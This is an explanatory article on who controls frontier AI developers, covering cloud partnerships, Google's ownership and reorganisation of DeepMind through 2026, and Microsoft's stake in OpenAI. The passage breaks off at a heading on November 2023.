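# Mergers, partnerships and reorganisations among leading AI developers, and who controls frontier AI as a result

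## What it means to control a frontier AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing and spending, counted five laboratories at the front in computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are divisions of much larger companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies, but they have relied on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for money, computing power and sales.

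That reliance makes "control" hard to define. A shareholder may own much of a laboratory without having a vote in it, and a supplier that owns no shares may run the computers that training depends on. It is easier to split control into separate powers and ask who holds each one.

### What a frontier developer needs

A developer needs capital, skilled staff, customers and compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train a model and run it for users.

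*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that the cost of training had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. It projected that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford. Those figures cover only the training of the finished model, a minority of the spending. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Serving customers is a further cost. According to Epoch AI's running collection *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023.

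Very few companies can build the data centres that frontier AI needs. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre drawing one gigawatt costs about $38 billion up front. In June 2026 it projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations before the end of the year. Access to chips narrows the field further. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to hand over documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In the resulting report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which draws on internal papers up to September 2024, FTC staff noted that Amazon, Google and Microsoft each design AI chips that developers can only rent through the designer's own cloud service. Nvidia sells its chips,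 but its widely used programming software, CUDA, works only with Nvidia hardware.

Capital has been easier to find than the 2024 projection implied, at least for the leaders. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reported that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion on hand and had made roughly $800 billion of compute commitments. He took these figures from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. Epoch AI concluded in an August 2026 case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. So a laboratory can now be rich and still depend on a handful of companies for its machines, though it has some choice among them. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute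 at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half.

AI developers also get some of their staff and customers through the large cloud companies. FTC staff found at least one partnership in which employees of one partner worked inside the other's teams, and one company described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also run online catalogues where business customers can rent models from several developers. DoorDash, the delivery company, built a voice assistant on models from Amazon's catalogue. A single cloud company can therefore invest in a developer, rent it computing power and sell access to its models, which ties the two closely together.

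### Four kinds of tie

In a merger or acquisition, one company takes full ownership of another. The buyer can then replace the board, while the acquired company keeps its staff contracts, research and models. Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 is the standard example.

A minority investment gives the investor less than half of a company's shares. The shares carry a claim on the company's profits and on the sale price if somebody buys it, but whether they also carry votes depends on their class. FTC staff cited press reports that Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic had no votes. The parties can also agree to limit a stake. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reported that Amazon's stake in Anthropic is capped at 12 per cent and that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets.

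A partnership contract creates duties without ownership. It may commit the laboratory to buy compute, promise the partner a percentage of sales or restrict dealings with rivals. It often includes a licence, which is permission to use something another company owns. A licence is exclusive if nobody else may receive the same permission. A contract can change without a change in ownership, and vice versa. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's models and products, which runs through 2032, would no longer be exclusive, and that it remained a major shareholder.

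An internal reorganisation changes the teams, powers or legal forms inside a company. When Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in April 2023, the same shareholders owned both before and after. OpenAI's reorganisation of October 2025 also settled how much each investor owned. According to *Ahead of AGI, Microsoft and OpenAI Redefine Their Partnership* (Mohamed, 2025), the non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the resulting public benefit corporation, and Microsoft holds 27 per cent. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that also has a legal duty to pursue a social mission.

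These ties differ most in how they end. An owner keeps its power until it sells, a contract partner keeps its rights until the contract expires or the parties rewrite it, and a company can undo its own reorganisation whenever its board chooses. Some deals fall between these categories. Since 2024, for example, large companies have hired start-ups' leading staff and licensed their technology without buying the start-ups themselves. Competition authorities have their own legal tests for whether any of these arrangements counts as a merger.

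### Five questions

The same questions apply to every arrangement:

1. Who appoints and dismisses the leaders?
2. Who holds the weights, and who may deploy or change the model?
3. Who supplies the compute?
4. Who receives the money?
5. Who can stop training or release?

In most companies the shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive. A board seat carries a vote on budgets, strategy and large corporate changes, while a board observer attends without a vote. Microsoft had an observer at OpenAI until July 2024. Voting power need not match money invested, as Anthropic's plans for its public listing show. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the seven founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, and buyers of ordinary shares will get the remaining 49.9 per cent. A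 separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of the board. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the trust may not have the final say despite its power over the board.

A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that it learns in training and that determine its output. Anyone with a copy, the code to run it and enough compute can operate the model without its developer. Most leading developers keep their weights to themselves and sell access through their own servers or a partner's. A partner that holds the weights may still be limited by its licence, which can allow it to run and sell a model but forbid further training. FTC staff found that more than one of the partnerships gave the cloud company access to core technology, in some cases with the right to test or commercialise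 it. Such rights are of little use without people, compute and data. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, claimed in November 2023 that his company had all four and could carry on OpenAI's work alone if OpenAI vanished.

A developer may get its compute from a parent company, one cloud provider or several. Each supplier's influence over the developer depends on how much of the total it provides, for how long, and whether the developer has promised to use nobody else. OpenAI, for example, made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider in 2019.

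A partner can receive money from an AI developer in three ways. As a shareholder, it has a claim on profits. It may also receive a revenue share, a fixed percentage of sales owed whether or not the developer makes a profit. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 per cent, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). Finally, the partner may sell the developer compute, which can quickly return the money it invested. According to public reports that FTC staff collected, Google had invested about $2.55 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. FTC staff call this "circular spending".

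*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. This is a demanding definition, because an off switch does not meet it unless a particular person has the information, authority and time to use it. The paper argues that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. This is a judgement of the industry, not a survey result, but it gives a useful standard for treating a power to stop as only a claim until someone has used or tested it. The power to stop may also be divided, since cancelling a training run, holding back a finished model and withdrawing one that customers already use may each need a different person's consent.

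### An invented example

Suppose a cloud company, Harbour, owns 30 per cent of a laboratory, Finch. Harbour's shares carry votes, but it has no board seat. Finch's founders own 51 per cent and vote together, and other investors own 19 per cent. Harbour has a copy of the weights of Finch's current model, with a licence to run and sell it for six years but not to train it further. Harbour also supplies 80 per cent of Finch's compute. Finch takes in $10 billion a year and spends $6 billion on compute and $3 billion on everything else, leaving a profit of $1 billion.

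The founders choose the board, and through it the chief executive, because they hold 51 per cent of the votes. Finch and Harbour both hold the weights and may deploy the model, but only Finch may change it. Harbour supplies most of the compute for $4.8 billion a year, out of which it must pay for chips, buildings and power. That payment is sixteen times its $0.3 billion share of the profit.

Finch and Harbour have different powers to stop AI development or withdraw a model. Finch's board can cancel a training run or hold back a new model. Harbour can't order either, but it can make the next run very hard by declining to renew the supply of compute. Finch can close its own service for the model already on sale, but Harbour's customers can keep using Harbour's copy, so both companies must agree to withdraw the model completely while the licence lasts.

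The table changes one term at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Term changed | Leaders | Weights | Compute | Money | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour gets one of seven board seats | Harbour has one vote in seven | Same | Same | Same | Harbour learns of plans sooner but cannot block them |
| Harbour buys 21 points from the founders and holds 51 per cent | Harbour elects the board | Harbour controls both copies | Same | Its profit share rises to $0.51 billion | Harbour can stop training, release and existing use |
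| Harbour sells its whole stake to small investors | Same | Same | Same | It loses its $0.3 billion profit share | Same |
| The licence ends and Harbour deletes its copy | Same | Finch alone | Same | Harbour loses its sales of the model | Finch alone can withdraw the model |
| Harbour supplies 20 per cent of the compute | Same | Same | Mostly other suppliers | Harbour's compute income falls to $1.2 billion | Harbour has little power to delay training |
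| Finch pays Harbour 10 per cent of its revenue | Same | Same | Same | Harbour gains $0.7 billion overall | Same |

Harbour's revenue share, ten per cent of sales, is $1 billion, which uses up the whole profit. Harbour therefore receives $1 billion instead of its $0.3 billion claim on that profit, and the other shareholders lose $0.7 billion.

Selling the stake changes only one answer, even though news reports usually mention the stake first. That result depends on the founders' majority. If many small investors held the other 70 per cent instead, and owners of only three-fifths of those shares voted, the total cast would be 30 plus 42, or 72 points, and a majority would be anything over 36. Harbour would still have 30 per cent and no seat of its own, but it could choose the directors with the support of just over one in seven of the other votes cast.

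Microsoft's position at OpenAI after October 2025 resembles the starting case. Microsoft (2025) put its holding at roughly 27 per cent, counting all securities that could convert into shares. Microsoft kept rights covering OpenAI's model weights, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure cloud services.

### Main events, 2014–2026

FTC staff record the events up to 2024, apart from the reorganisation inside Google; the companies' own announcements and filings supply the later ones.

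| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests in OpenAI and becomes its exclusive cloud provider |
| January 2023 | Microsoft and OpenAI extend their partnership |
| April 2023 | Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind |
| September 2023 | Amazon and Anthropic announce their partnership |
| March–August 2024 | Microsoft, Amazon and Google make hiring and licensing deals with Inflection, Adept and Character.AI respectively |
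| July 2024 | Microsoft gives up its observer seat on OpenAI's board |
| October 2025 | OpenAI reorganises its for-profit company and signs a new agreement with Microsoft |
| April 2026 | Microsoft and OpenAI amend the agreement, and Microsoft's licence becomes non-exclusive |
| October 2026 | Anthropic files to sell shares to the public |

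## Google and DeepMind from purchase to integration

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could handle almost any intellectual task. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and Google's parent, Alphabet, still owns all of it.

No outside investor has a vote in DeepMind and no contract between it and Google is due to expire, so Google's control ought to be the clearest case among the frontier developers. But DeepMind ran its own research from London for nine years after Google bought it, and its leaders spent much of that time trying to make their independence permanent. Google then brought the laboratory under closer management in stages, most recently in August and September 2026.

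### Autonomy by promise and autonomy by law

A subsidiary is autonomous to the extent that it can choose its research, staff and partners without the parent's approval. This freedom usually depends on a promise from the parent's chief executive not to interfere, and the subsidiary keeps its own name, offices and head. The arrangement may work well for years, but the same chief executive, or the next one, can end it unilaterally.

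A subsidiary's autonomy is legally secure only if someone outside the parent can enforce it. For example, a non-profit organisation might hold the right to appoint directors, or the founders might keep a special share that lets them block certain changes. Writing independence into the subsidiary's constitution isn't enough. In Britain, where DeepMind is registered, the Companies Act 2006 allows a company to adopt rules that an ordinary shareholder vote cannot change, but all the shareholders acting together can still change them. A sole shareholder can therefore rewrite every rule, and can also remove any director by a simple vote.

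So the practical test of any concession to DeepMind is whether Google could take it back without anyone else's agreement.

### The purchase and the ethics board

Google confirmed its purchase of DeepMind on 26 January 2014, and press reports put the price at between $400 million and $650 million. DeepMind had wealthy investors, including Elon Musk and the venture capital firm Founders Fund, but it needed a backer that could pay for more researchers and much more compute. Facebook and Musk had also pursued the company, so the founders had some bargaining power, which they reportedly used to obtain terms on safety.

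In *DeepMind and Google* (2019), a long article for The Economist's magazine *1843*, the journalist Hodson asked which company was in charge. According to 9to5Google's summary of the article, a person familiar with the deal described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which both sides signed in the year before the purchase. It prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind might create. Futurism, a news site that also covered the article, added that Hassabis and his original team, not Google, controlled the board.

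On these terms, Google would have owned every share in DeepMind without controlling AGI, the most valuable thing DeepMind might produce. The agreement may have been weaker than that. The account of the contract comes from an unnamed person, neither company has published the text, and both declined to reveal who sat on the board. The board's main power also depended on the arrival of AGI, which has no agreed definition, so the board could not have used that power until somebody declared that a system qualified.

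The agreement was also difficult to enforce because it was between Google and DeepMind, which Google owned after the sale. The parties to a contract can cancel or amend it whenever they agree, and Google could choose the directors who would agree on DeepMind's behalf. The founders could have blocked this only if they had signed in their own right or held another legally enforceable claim. Despite its legal form, the agreement may have protected DeepMind's autonomy only for as long as Google chose to honour it.

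### The founders' attempt to win a separate legal structure

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure. One idea was a structure used by non-profit organisations. The founders thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build.

British non-profits often register as companies limited by guarantee, which have members instead of shareholders. With this structure, Google could have kept funding DeepMind's research and licensed the results, but it would have had no shares with which to replace the board. DeepMind would then have been more like OpenAI, where a non-profit foundation controls the company and Microsoft holds its rights to the technology by contract.

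Google called off the talks, and DeepMind told its staff so in April 2021. According to the Journal, an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. This board was nearly the reverse of the one Hodson had described two years earlier.

Google did not publish its reasons, but its incentives were clear. It had covered DeepMind's losses for years, and the proposal would have ended its ownership of research it had paid for. The founders had little to offer in return. Before the sale they could have refused Google's money or chosen another buyer, but afterwards they could only threaten to leave. One of them, Suleyman, had already announced in December 2019 that he was moving to a policy job at Google.

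### The merger with Google Brain

Google had another large AI laboratory, Google Brain, based at its headquarters in Mountain View, California. Researchers there had helped invent the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's chatbots. According to Google DeepMind's own history, Brain also developed Imagen, which generates images from text, and used a language model to direct robots. So Google was paying for two groups of leading researchers, each with its own head and need for chips.

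That became harder to defend after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google's managers feared for the search business and declared a "code red" (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Fortune). Google earns much of its income from advertisements next to search results, and people who ask a chatbot instead may never see those results. OpenAI had also built ChatGPT on the Transformer, so Google was losing ground in a technology its own staff had developed.

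Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, announced on 20 April 2023 that Brain and DeepMind would become one unit, Google DeepMind. The Verge's *Google's big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team* quotes him as writing that the combined groups would "significantly accelerate our progress". BestHub's summary of the announcement, *Google Merges DeepMind and Google Brain into Google DeepMind*, reports that Hassabis told staff they needed to work faster, collaborate more closely and simplify their decisions. The merger pooled the laboratories' researchers, computing power and infrastructure. Pooling matters for large language models because training one occupies many chips at once, and two laboratories with separate projects would have had to divide the supply.

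Hassabis became chief executive of the new unit. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI work, became chief scientist. Eli Collins joined as vice president of product and Zoubin Ghahramani joined the research leadership. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind researcher since 2012, chaired a new scientific committee that oversaw the direction of research.

Ownership stayed the same, but power inside Google shifted considerably. DeepMind lost its remaining independence, and its long campaign for autonomy ended. For about two years, however, Hassabis had more influence over Google, because his unit was now responsible for building the models its products relied on.

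### Product and safety teams, 2024–2025

Google next put more of its AI work under DeepMind. In April 2024 Pichai moved the model-building teams in Google Research, a separate research division, into Google DeepMind. He also moved that division's Responsible AI teams, to bring them closer to where Google builds its models. In October 2024 he added the team behind the Gemini app, Google's rival to ChatGPT. Analytics Insight described this as merging research and product engineering, with Sissie Hsiao in charge of the app team. In the same reshuffle, Google moved the Google Assistant team to the division that makes its phones and other devices. Early in 2025 the teams that offer Gemini to outside software developers also joined DeepMind.

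These moves gave a research laboratory a consumer product with a very large audience. Hassabis may have asked for them. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, reports one account in which Hassabis demanded and got more control after an embarrassing failure of Google's image generator in 2024. That year's transfers are consistent with this account, but they could also have been meant to shorten the path from research to product.

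In June 2025 Google began to divide that control. Pichai gave Kavukcuoglu, by then DeepMind's chief technology officer, the new title of chief AI architect and made him a senior vice president. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) described a memo announcing the appointment and reported that he would move from London to California. In the new role he would report directly to Pichai and work to bring DeepMind's models into Google's products faster. He would remain DeepMind's technology chief, reporting to Hassabis.

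This gave Kavukcuoglu two bosses. As DeepMind's chief technology officer, he reported to Hassabis, and as Google's chief AI architect, he reported to Pichai, who was also Hassabis's boss. If the two jobs conflicted, Pichai would have the final say. No law or contract prevented the change, and Pichai could make it with one memo.

### The reorganisation of 5 August 2026

Pichai told staff on 5 August 2026 that Hassabis would step down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which consists of two messages from Pichai and Hassabis, describes the new arrangement. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Kavukcuoglu became senior vice president of Google DeepMind, reporting to Pichai, and remained chief AI architect. In his new role he oversaw Gemini model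 development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the developer teams.

Google did not appoint a new chief executive for the laboratory. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, some DeepMind employees saw this as a further loss of standing because the unit's head had become one of Google's many senior vice presidents. Three engineers told Nolan that Google was partly absorbing the laboratory into the rest of the company, and one of them called it a small step in an existing trend. A Google spokesperson disagreed, telling Nolan that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

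Management can withdraw the promise in that reply, and the new position of chair adds no legal safeguard. A chair normally leads the board that can dismiss the chief executive, but Pichai described a much lesser role in which Hassabis would stay in close contact with the teams and advise them on models and research. Neither man named any decision that would require the chair's consent.

Kavukcuoglu came from inside the laboratory. He founded its deep learning team and led the work on WaveNet, a system that generates speech, and on DQN, which learned to play Atari games. The Atari research reportedly first drew Google to DeepMind. In his own memo, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, he wrote that the mission had not changed, but that his "primary focus" would be a clear path to delivering the planned Gemini models.

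On the same day, Google announced that Dean was leaving after 27 years. He was starting Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, another long-serving Google engineer. The public benefit corporation aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Oriol Vinyals, a vice president at DeepMind, and Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain, joined them. A Google spokesperson told Axios that Dean's departure and Hassabis's change of job were unrelated. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5 per cent on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

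Google will be a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its cloud computing. Pichai also expected the two companies to collaborate on a research framework for machine learning systems. He did not state the size of Google's stake or whether it would include voting rights. Dean told The New York Times that the founders might sometimes make decisions that were not in the company's purest financial interest, which would be harder at a public company. The company's public benefit form legally allows its directors to do this.

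Google had employed these four people, could direct their work and owned whatever they invented on the job. It now has a stake in their company, which is also a customer for its cloud and has agreed to collaborate with it. These ties may prove profitable, and they keep Google close to the research, but it can no longer direct Dean's work.

### The responsibility team moves to global affairs

According to reports in late August 2026, Google was also moving a team of about 90 people who work on AI responsibility from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. The move was part of a wider reorganisation planned for early September. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that some people inside Google worried the move would reduce the team's independence and make it harder to find risks and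 cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reported a fear that the team would lose access.

Access is the most concrete of these worries. People who test an unreleased model need a copy of it or a connection to it, enough chips, and early notice of planned changes. A team inside the laboratory can usually get these from colleagues, while a team elsewhere in the company has to make requests that compete with product deadlines. Pichai gave much the same reason in April 2024 for moving the Responsible AI teams into DeepMind, which was meant to bring them closer to the models.

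The reviewers' independence is harder to judge. A team that reports to the laboratory's head reviews its own boss's work, and at Google DeepMind that boss now has a mandate to ship Gemini models quickly. Moving the reviewers out of his reporting line could in principle make them freer to object. But their new department lobbies governments, and a frank report on a dangerous model makes it harder to present the company's products in the best light.

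The reports describe worries about what might happen, and they cite no example of a risk that the team missed or a warning that Google suppressed. Whether those worries prove right depends mainly on whether the team keeps its compute, its headcount and its access to models before release, all of which Google controls. The team's place in DeepMind had no more legal protection than DeepMind's own place in Google.

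### A turn to products, or Hassabis's own choice?

Some people close to Google saw the August reorganisation as a change of strategy, in which Google turned a scientific institution into a product business and moved its leadership to California. Others thought Hassabis wanted to do something else.

The Financial Times, as relayed in Insider.gr's *Google*, described a shift from the research culture of the London laboratory towards a business built on AI products, with growing influence for Sergey Brin, the Google co-founder who had come out of retirement to work on AI. Google had a commercial reason for such a change, because Gemini 3.5 Pro, its planned flagship model, had missed three release dates and the company's models lagged far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI in writing software. An engineer told Nolan that when something at Google performs badly, the company usually responds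 with a huge reorganisation and a new division of compute.

Hassabis wrote that he had decided to hand over daily operations to concentrate on the larger questions around AGI and on curing diseases through Isomorphic Labs. Constantin, citing the news site Semafor, reports that Hassabis had been withdrawing from daily management for a year, had been passing consumer AI and Gemini to Kavukcuoglu, and had never much enjoyed being a technology executive. Google did not link the change to any delay in its models.

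The handover began before the troubles of 2026, which counts against the idea that Google removed Hassabis because of the delays. Kavukcuoglu received his wider role in June 2025, and later that year Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals and alarmed OpenAI enough that it declared its own code red. The delays may have sped up the handover, as the same engineer suspected.

But Hassabis's wish to step back does not explain why Google ended the title of DeepMind chief executive instead of passing it to Kavukcuoglu, or why Gemini's leaders are concentrated in Mountain View. Most of the evidence supports the view that Hassabis was glad to leave a job that Google also wanted to reshape. Staff reactions were mixed, and one DeepMind engineer told Nolan that some employees wondered whether Hassabis, as chair, would end up leaving the company altogether.

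Kavukcuoglu was still in the post on 30 November, when the Financial Times published an interview with him. Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* reports that he described the lead in AI as "priority zero" for Google. An Arabic version of the interview, by Morris, *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, adds that he still worked very closely with Hassabis. He acknowledged, however, that Hassabis's priorities had moved away from research on leading language models. The chair had therefore become less involved in the laboratory's central business in practice as well as on paper.

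### What full ownership secures

Because Google owns DeepMind, almost all of the five questions about control have clear answers. Pichai chooses the head of the laboratory. Google holds the weights of the Gemini models and decides which products use them. It supplies the compute from its own data centres and chips, the tensor processing units (TPUs). Alphabet is entitled to the profits. DeepMind's British company reported revenue of £1.33 billion and net income of £174 million in 2024, but its main customer is Alphabet, so these figures largely reflect payments within the group. Google's managers can also cancel a training run or hold back a model.

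They have used this authority against the wishes of many staff. In February 2025 Google removed from its published AI principles a 2018 commitment not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it signed an agreement that lets the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider, but Google kept the agreement.

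Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June over the agreement. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* he writes that he wanted the laboratory's ethical commitments to "hold under pressure". He spent several months asking senior and respected people to help, but nearly all declined. In May, a group of London staff began campaigning for union recognition, the first formal attempt at any frontier laboratory. Google refused to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, the British conciliation service.

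These were the actions open to employees, who can petition, organise or leave. Nolan's account of the dispute mentions no intervention by an ethics board, even though the reported 2014 agreement was about the control of powerful AI. The weapons commitment also shows that a company's published principles offer little protection when the company can edit them.

Ownership alone does not explain the Pentagon agreement, since OpenAI signed a similar one and is not a subsidiary. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk and ordering the military to stop using its products. Anthropic's leaders could make that choice and accept the consequences because the company was independent. Legal autonomy would have given DeepMind's leaders the same choice, but nobody can know what they would have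 decided.

### What ownership did not secure

Google combined Brain and DeepMind under one name in April 2023, but their researchers stayed on separate continents. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the distance complicated decisions and frustrated staff on both sides, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*. London and Mountain View have an eight-hour time difference, so a question from one office may wait until the next day for an answer.

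Proximity to senior managers also mattered. The formal chain of command ran through London, but Pichai and Brin, two of the most powerful people in the company, were in California and regularly visited the floor in Mountain View where Gemini's staff worked. A Google employee told Bloomberg that Hassabis rarely appeared there. At an event in June 2026, two months before Kavukcuoglu formally replaced Hassabis, Brin said that he would "poke and prod" Kavukcuoglu and the team, and that Kavukcuoglu organised the groups and got them to deliver.

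Google's solution was to bring the leaders together. Kavukcuoglu moved to California, as did Sebastian Borgeaud, who heads an important project on AI coding. The moves came more than three years after the merger and twelve after the purchase. Google disputes that power has shifted away from London. Its spokesperson pointed out that Hassabis and much of DeepMind's leadership remain there, and the laboratory moved into a new London building in the summer. But Kavukcuoglu, who controls Gemini, now works in Mountain View.

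Google's ownership of DeepMind also did not stop senior researchers from leaving. In one week of June 2026, Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also went to Anthropic. David Silver, one of the London laboratory's best-known researchers, had left earlier in the year to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. After Vinyals left in August, Kavukcuoglu was the only one of Gemini's joint leaders still at Google.

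Staff gave Nolan several reasons for the departures. Rivals offered a great deal of money, and some researchers were frustrated that the company had fallen behind. Others were exhausted. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Another attraction was joining OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public.

That last reason puts a wholly owned laboratory at a disadvantage. DeepMind has no shares of its own to offer, so its researchers receive shares in Alphabet, whose price also reflects search, advertising, YouTube and the cloud business. If Gemini doubles in value, Alphabet's share price rises by much less. An employee who joins a private laboratory before it lists holds shares whose value depends on its models alone, which carries more risk but a much larger possible gain. Google responded by giving some people large retention and equity bonuses. It had earlier raised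 pay more widely, when Meta was making offers to its researchers. Employees told Nolan that this was not enough. Google replied that people often move between technology companies.

A parent company's interests can also steer a laboratory in the wrong direction. A third engineer traced Google's weakness in coding to the summer of 2025, when the company was trying to protect its search traffic and beat OpenAI at chat. Anthropic and OpenAI were meanwhile working on coding tools, which became one of the most profitable uses of AI. This is one person's view, and independent laboratories misjudge markets too. But Google's large search business gives it a reason to care about chat that Anthropic does not have.

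These losses can be overstated. By the end of November Google had released four new Gemini models, Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, and the Financial Times reported that they were competing at the top of the industry's benchmarks. In August the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Gemini was finished and that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory. Neon usage had set daily records in Google's coding tool and in the Gemini app, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, though Kavukcuoglu would not give user numbers.

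The researchers who left took their knowledge with them, but Google kept the code, weights, data, chips and several thousand other staff, which were enough to produce competitive models within months. As chief AI architect, Kavukcuoglu can also help settle disputes between Google's teams over scarce TPUs. DeepMind competes for these chips with Google's products and with its cloud division, which rents them to outside customers, including Anthropic, in which Google holds shares. An independent laboratory would have to negotiate with a supplier for that compute, whereas DeepMind's head can appeal to Pichai, who can overrule everyone else.

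The recovery is weak evidence that the August reorganisation worked. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that the company had identified the necessary investments six or seven months earlier, which would be April or May 2026, when Hassabis was still chief executive and Shazeer and Jumper had not yet left. People who left before the autumn models were released may have contributed a good deal to them. Models that Google began developing after August will be a better test of how much the departures hurt its work.

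## Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and who governs the company

OpenAI is legally separate from Microsoft, its main backer, an arrangement that DeepMind's founders sought from Google but did not get. A non-profit controls OpenAI and chooses its directors. Microsoft has committed $13 billion to the company since 2019 and owns about a quarter of it, but has never had a vote on its board. Even so, it helped to reverse the non-profit board's dismissal of Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023.

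Microsoft has a large economic interest in OpenAI but no formal control, meaning it has no legal right to choose the people who run the company. OpenAI's founders deliberately separated economic interest from control.

### The non-profit and the capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory whose stated mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its founders included Sam Altman, who later became chief executive, and Elon Musk, who left the board in 2018. Donations could not pay for the compute its mission required, and a non-profit has no shares to sell, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money and give employees a financial stake.

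The subsidiary capped each investor's return. For the first investors the cap was 100 times the amount invested, and anything above it would go to the non-profit. If a $10 million investment would otherwise have returned $5 billion, the investor would have received $1 billion and the non-profit the other $4 billion. The cap mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable, and its founders had that case in mind.

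The non-profit's board governed the for-profit subsidiary through a management company that the non-profit owned outright. Directors chose their own successors, and investors had no vote on who sat on the board. Most directors could not hold a financial interest in the business, and all had a duty to put the mission ahead of profit when the two conflicted. OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

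### What Microsoft's money bought

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and added more in 2021. In January 2023 it announced a further multi-year investment, which press reports put at $10 billion. Microsoft had paid $11.7 billion of its $13 billion commitment by the end of 2025, according to Game Industry Library's *Microsoft 10-Q Q3 FY2026* (2026), a summary of one of the company's quarterly reports to US regulators. A post on the link-sharing site bubbles.town, based on the next quarterly report, puts the total at $11.8 billion by the end of March 2026.

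According to press reports in January 2023, Microsoft would receive 75 per cent of the subsidiary's profits until it had recovered its investment, and then 49 per cent until it reached its profit cap. The 49 per cent was a share of future profits at a company that was losing money, though many people took it to mean that Microsoft owned nearly half of OpenAI. It gave Microsoft no power over the non-profit's board.

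Microsoft obtained its other rights by contract. It could use OpenAI's technology in its own products, was the exclusive cloud provider, and was due a share of revenue. These rights were valuable immediately, whereas the profit share might never pay anything. Microsoft did not get a board seat, a vote on the chief executive or a right to be consulted before the board replaced him.

### November 2023

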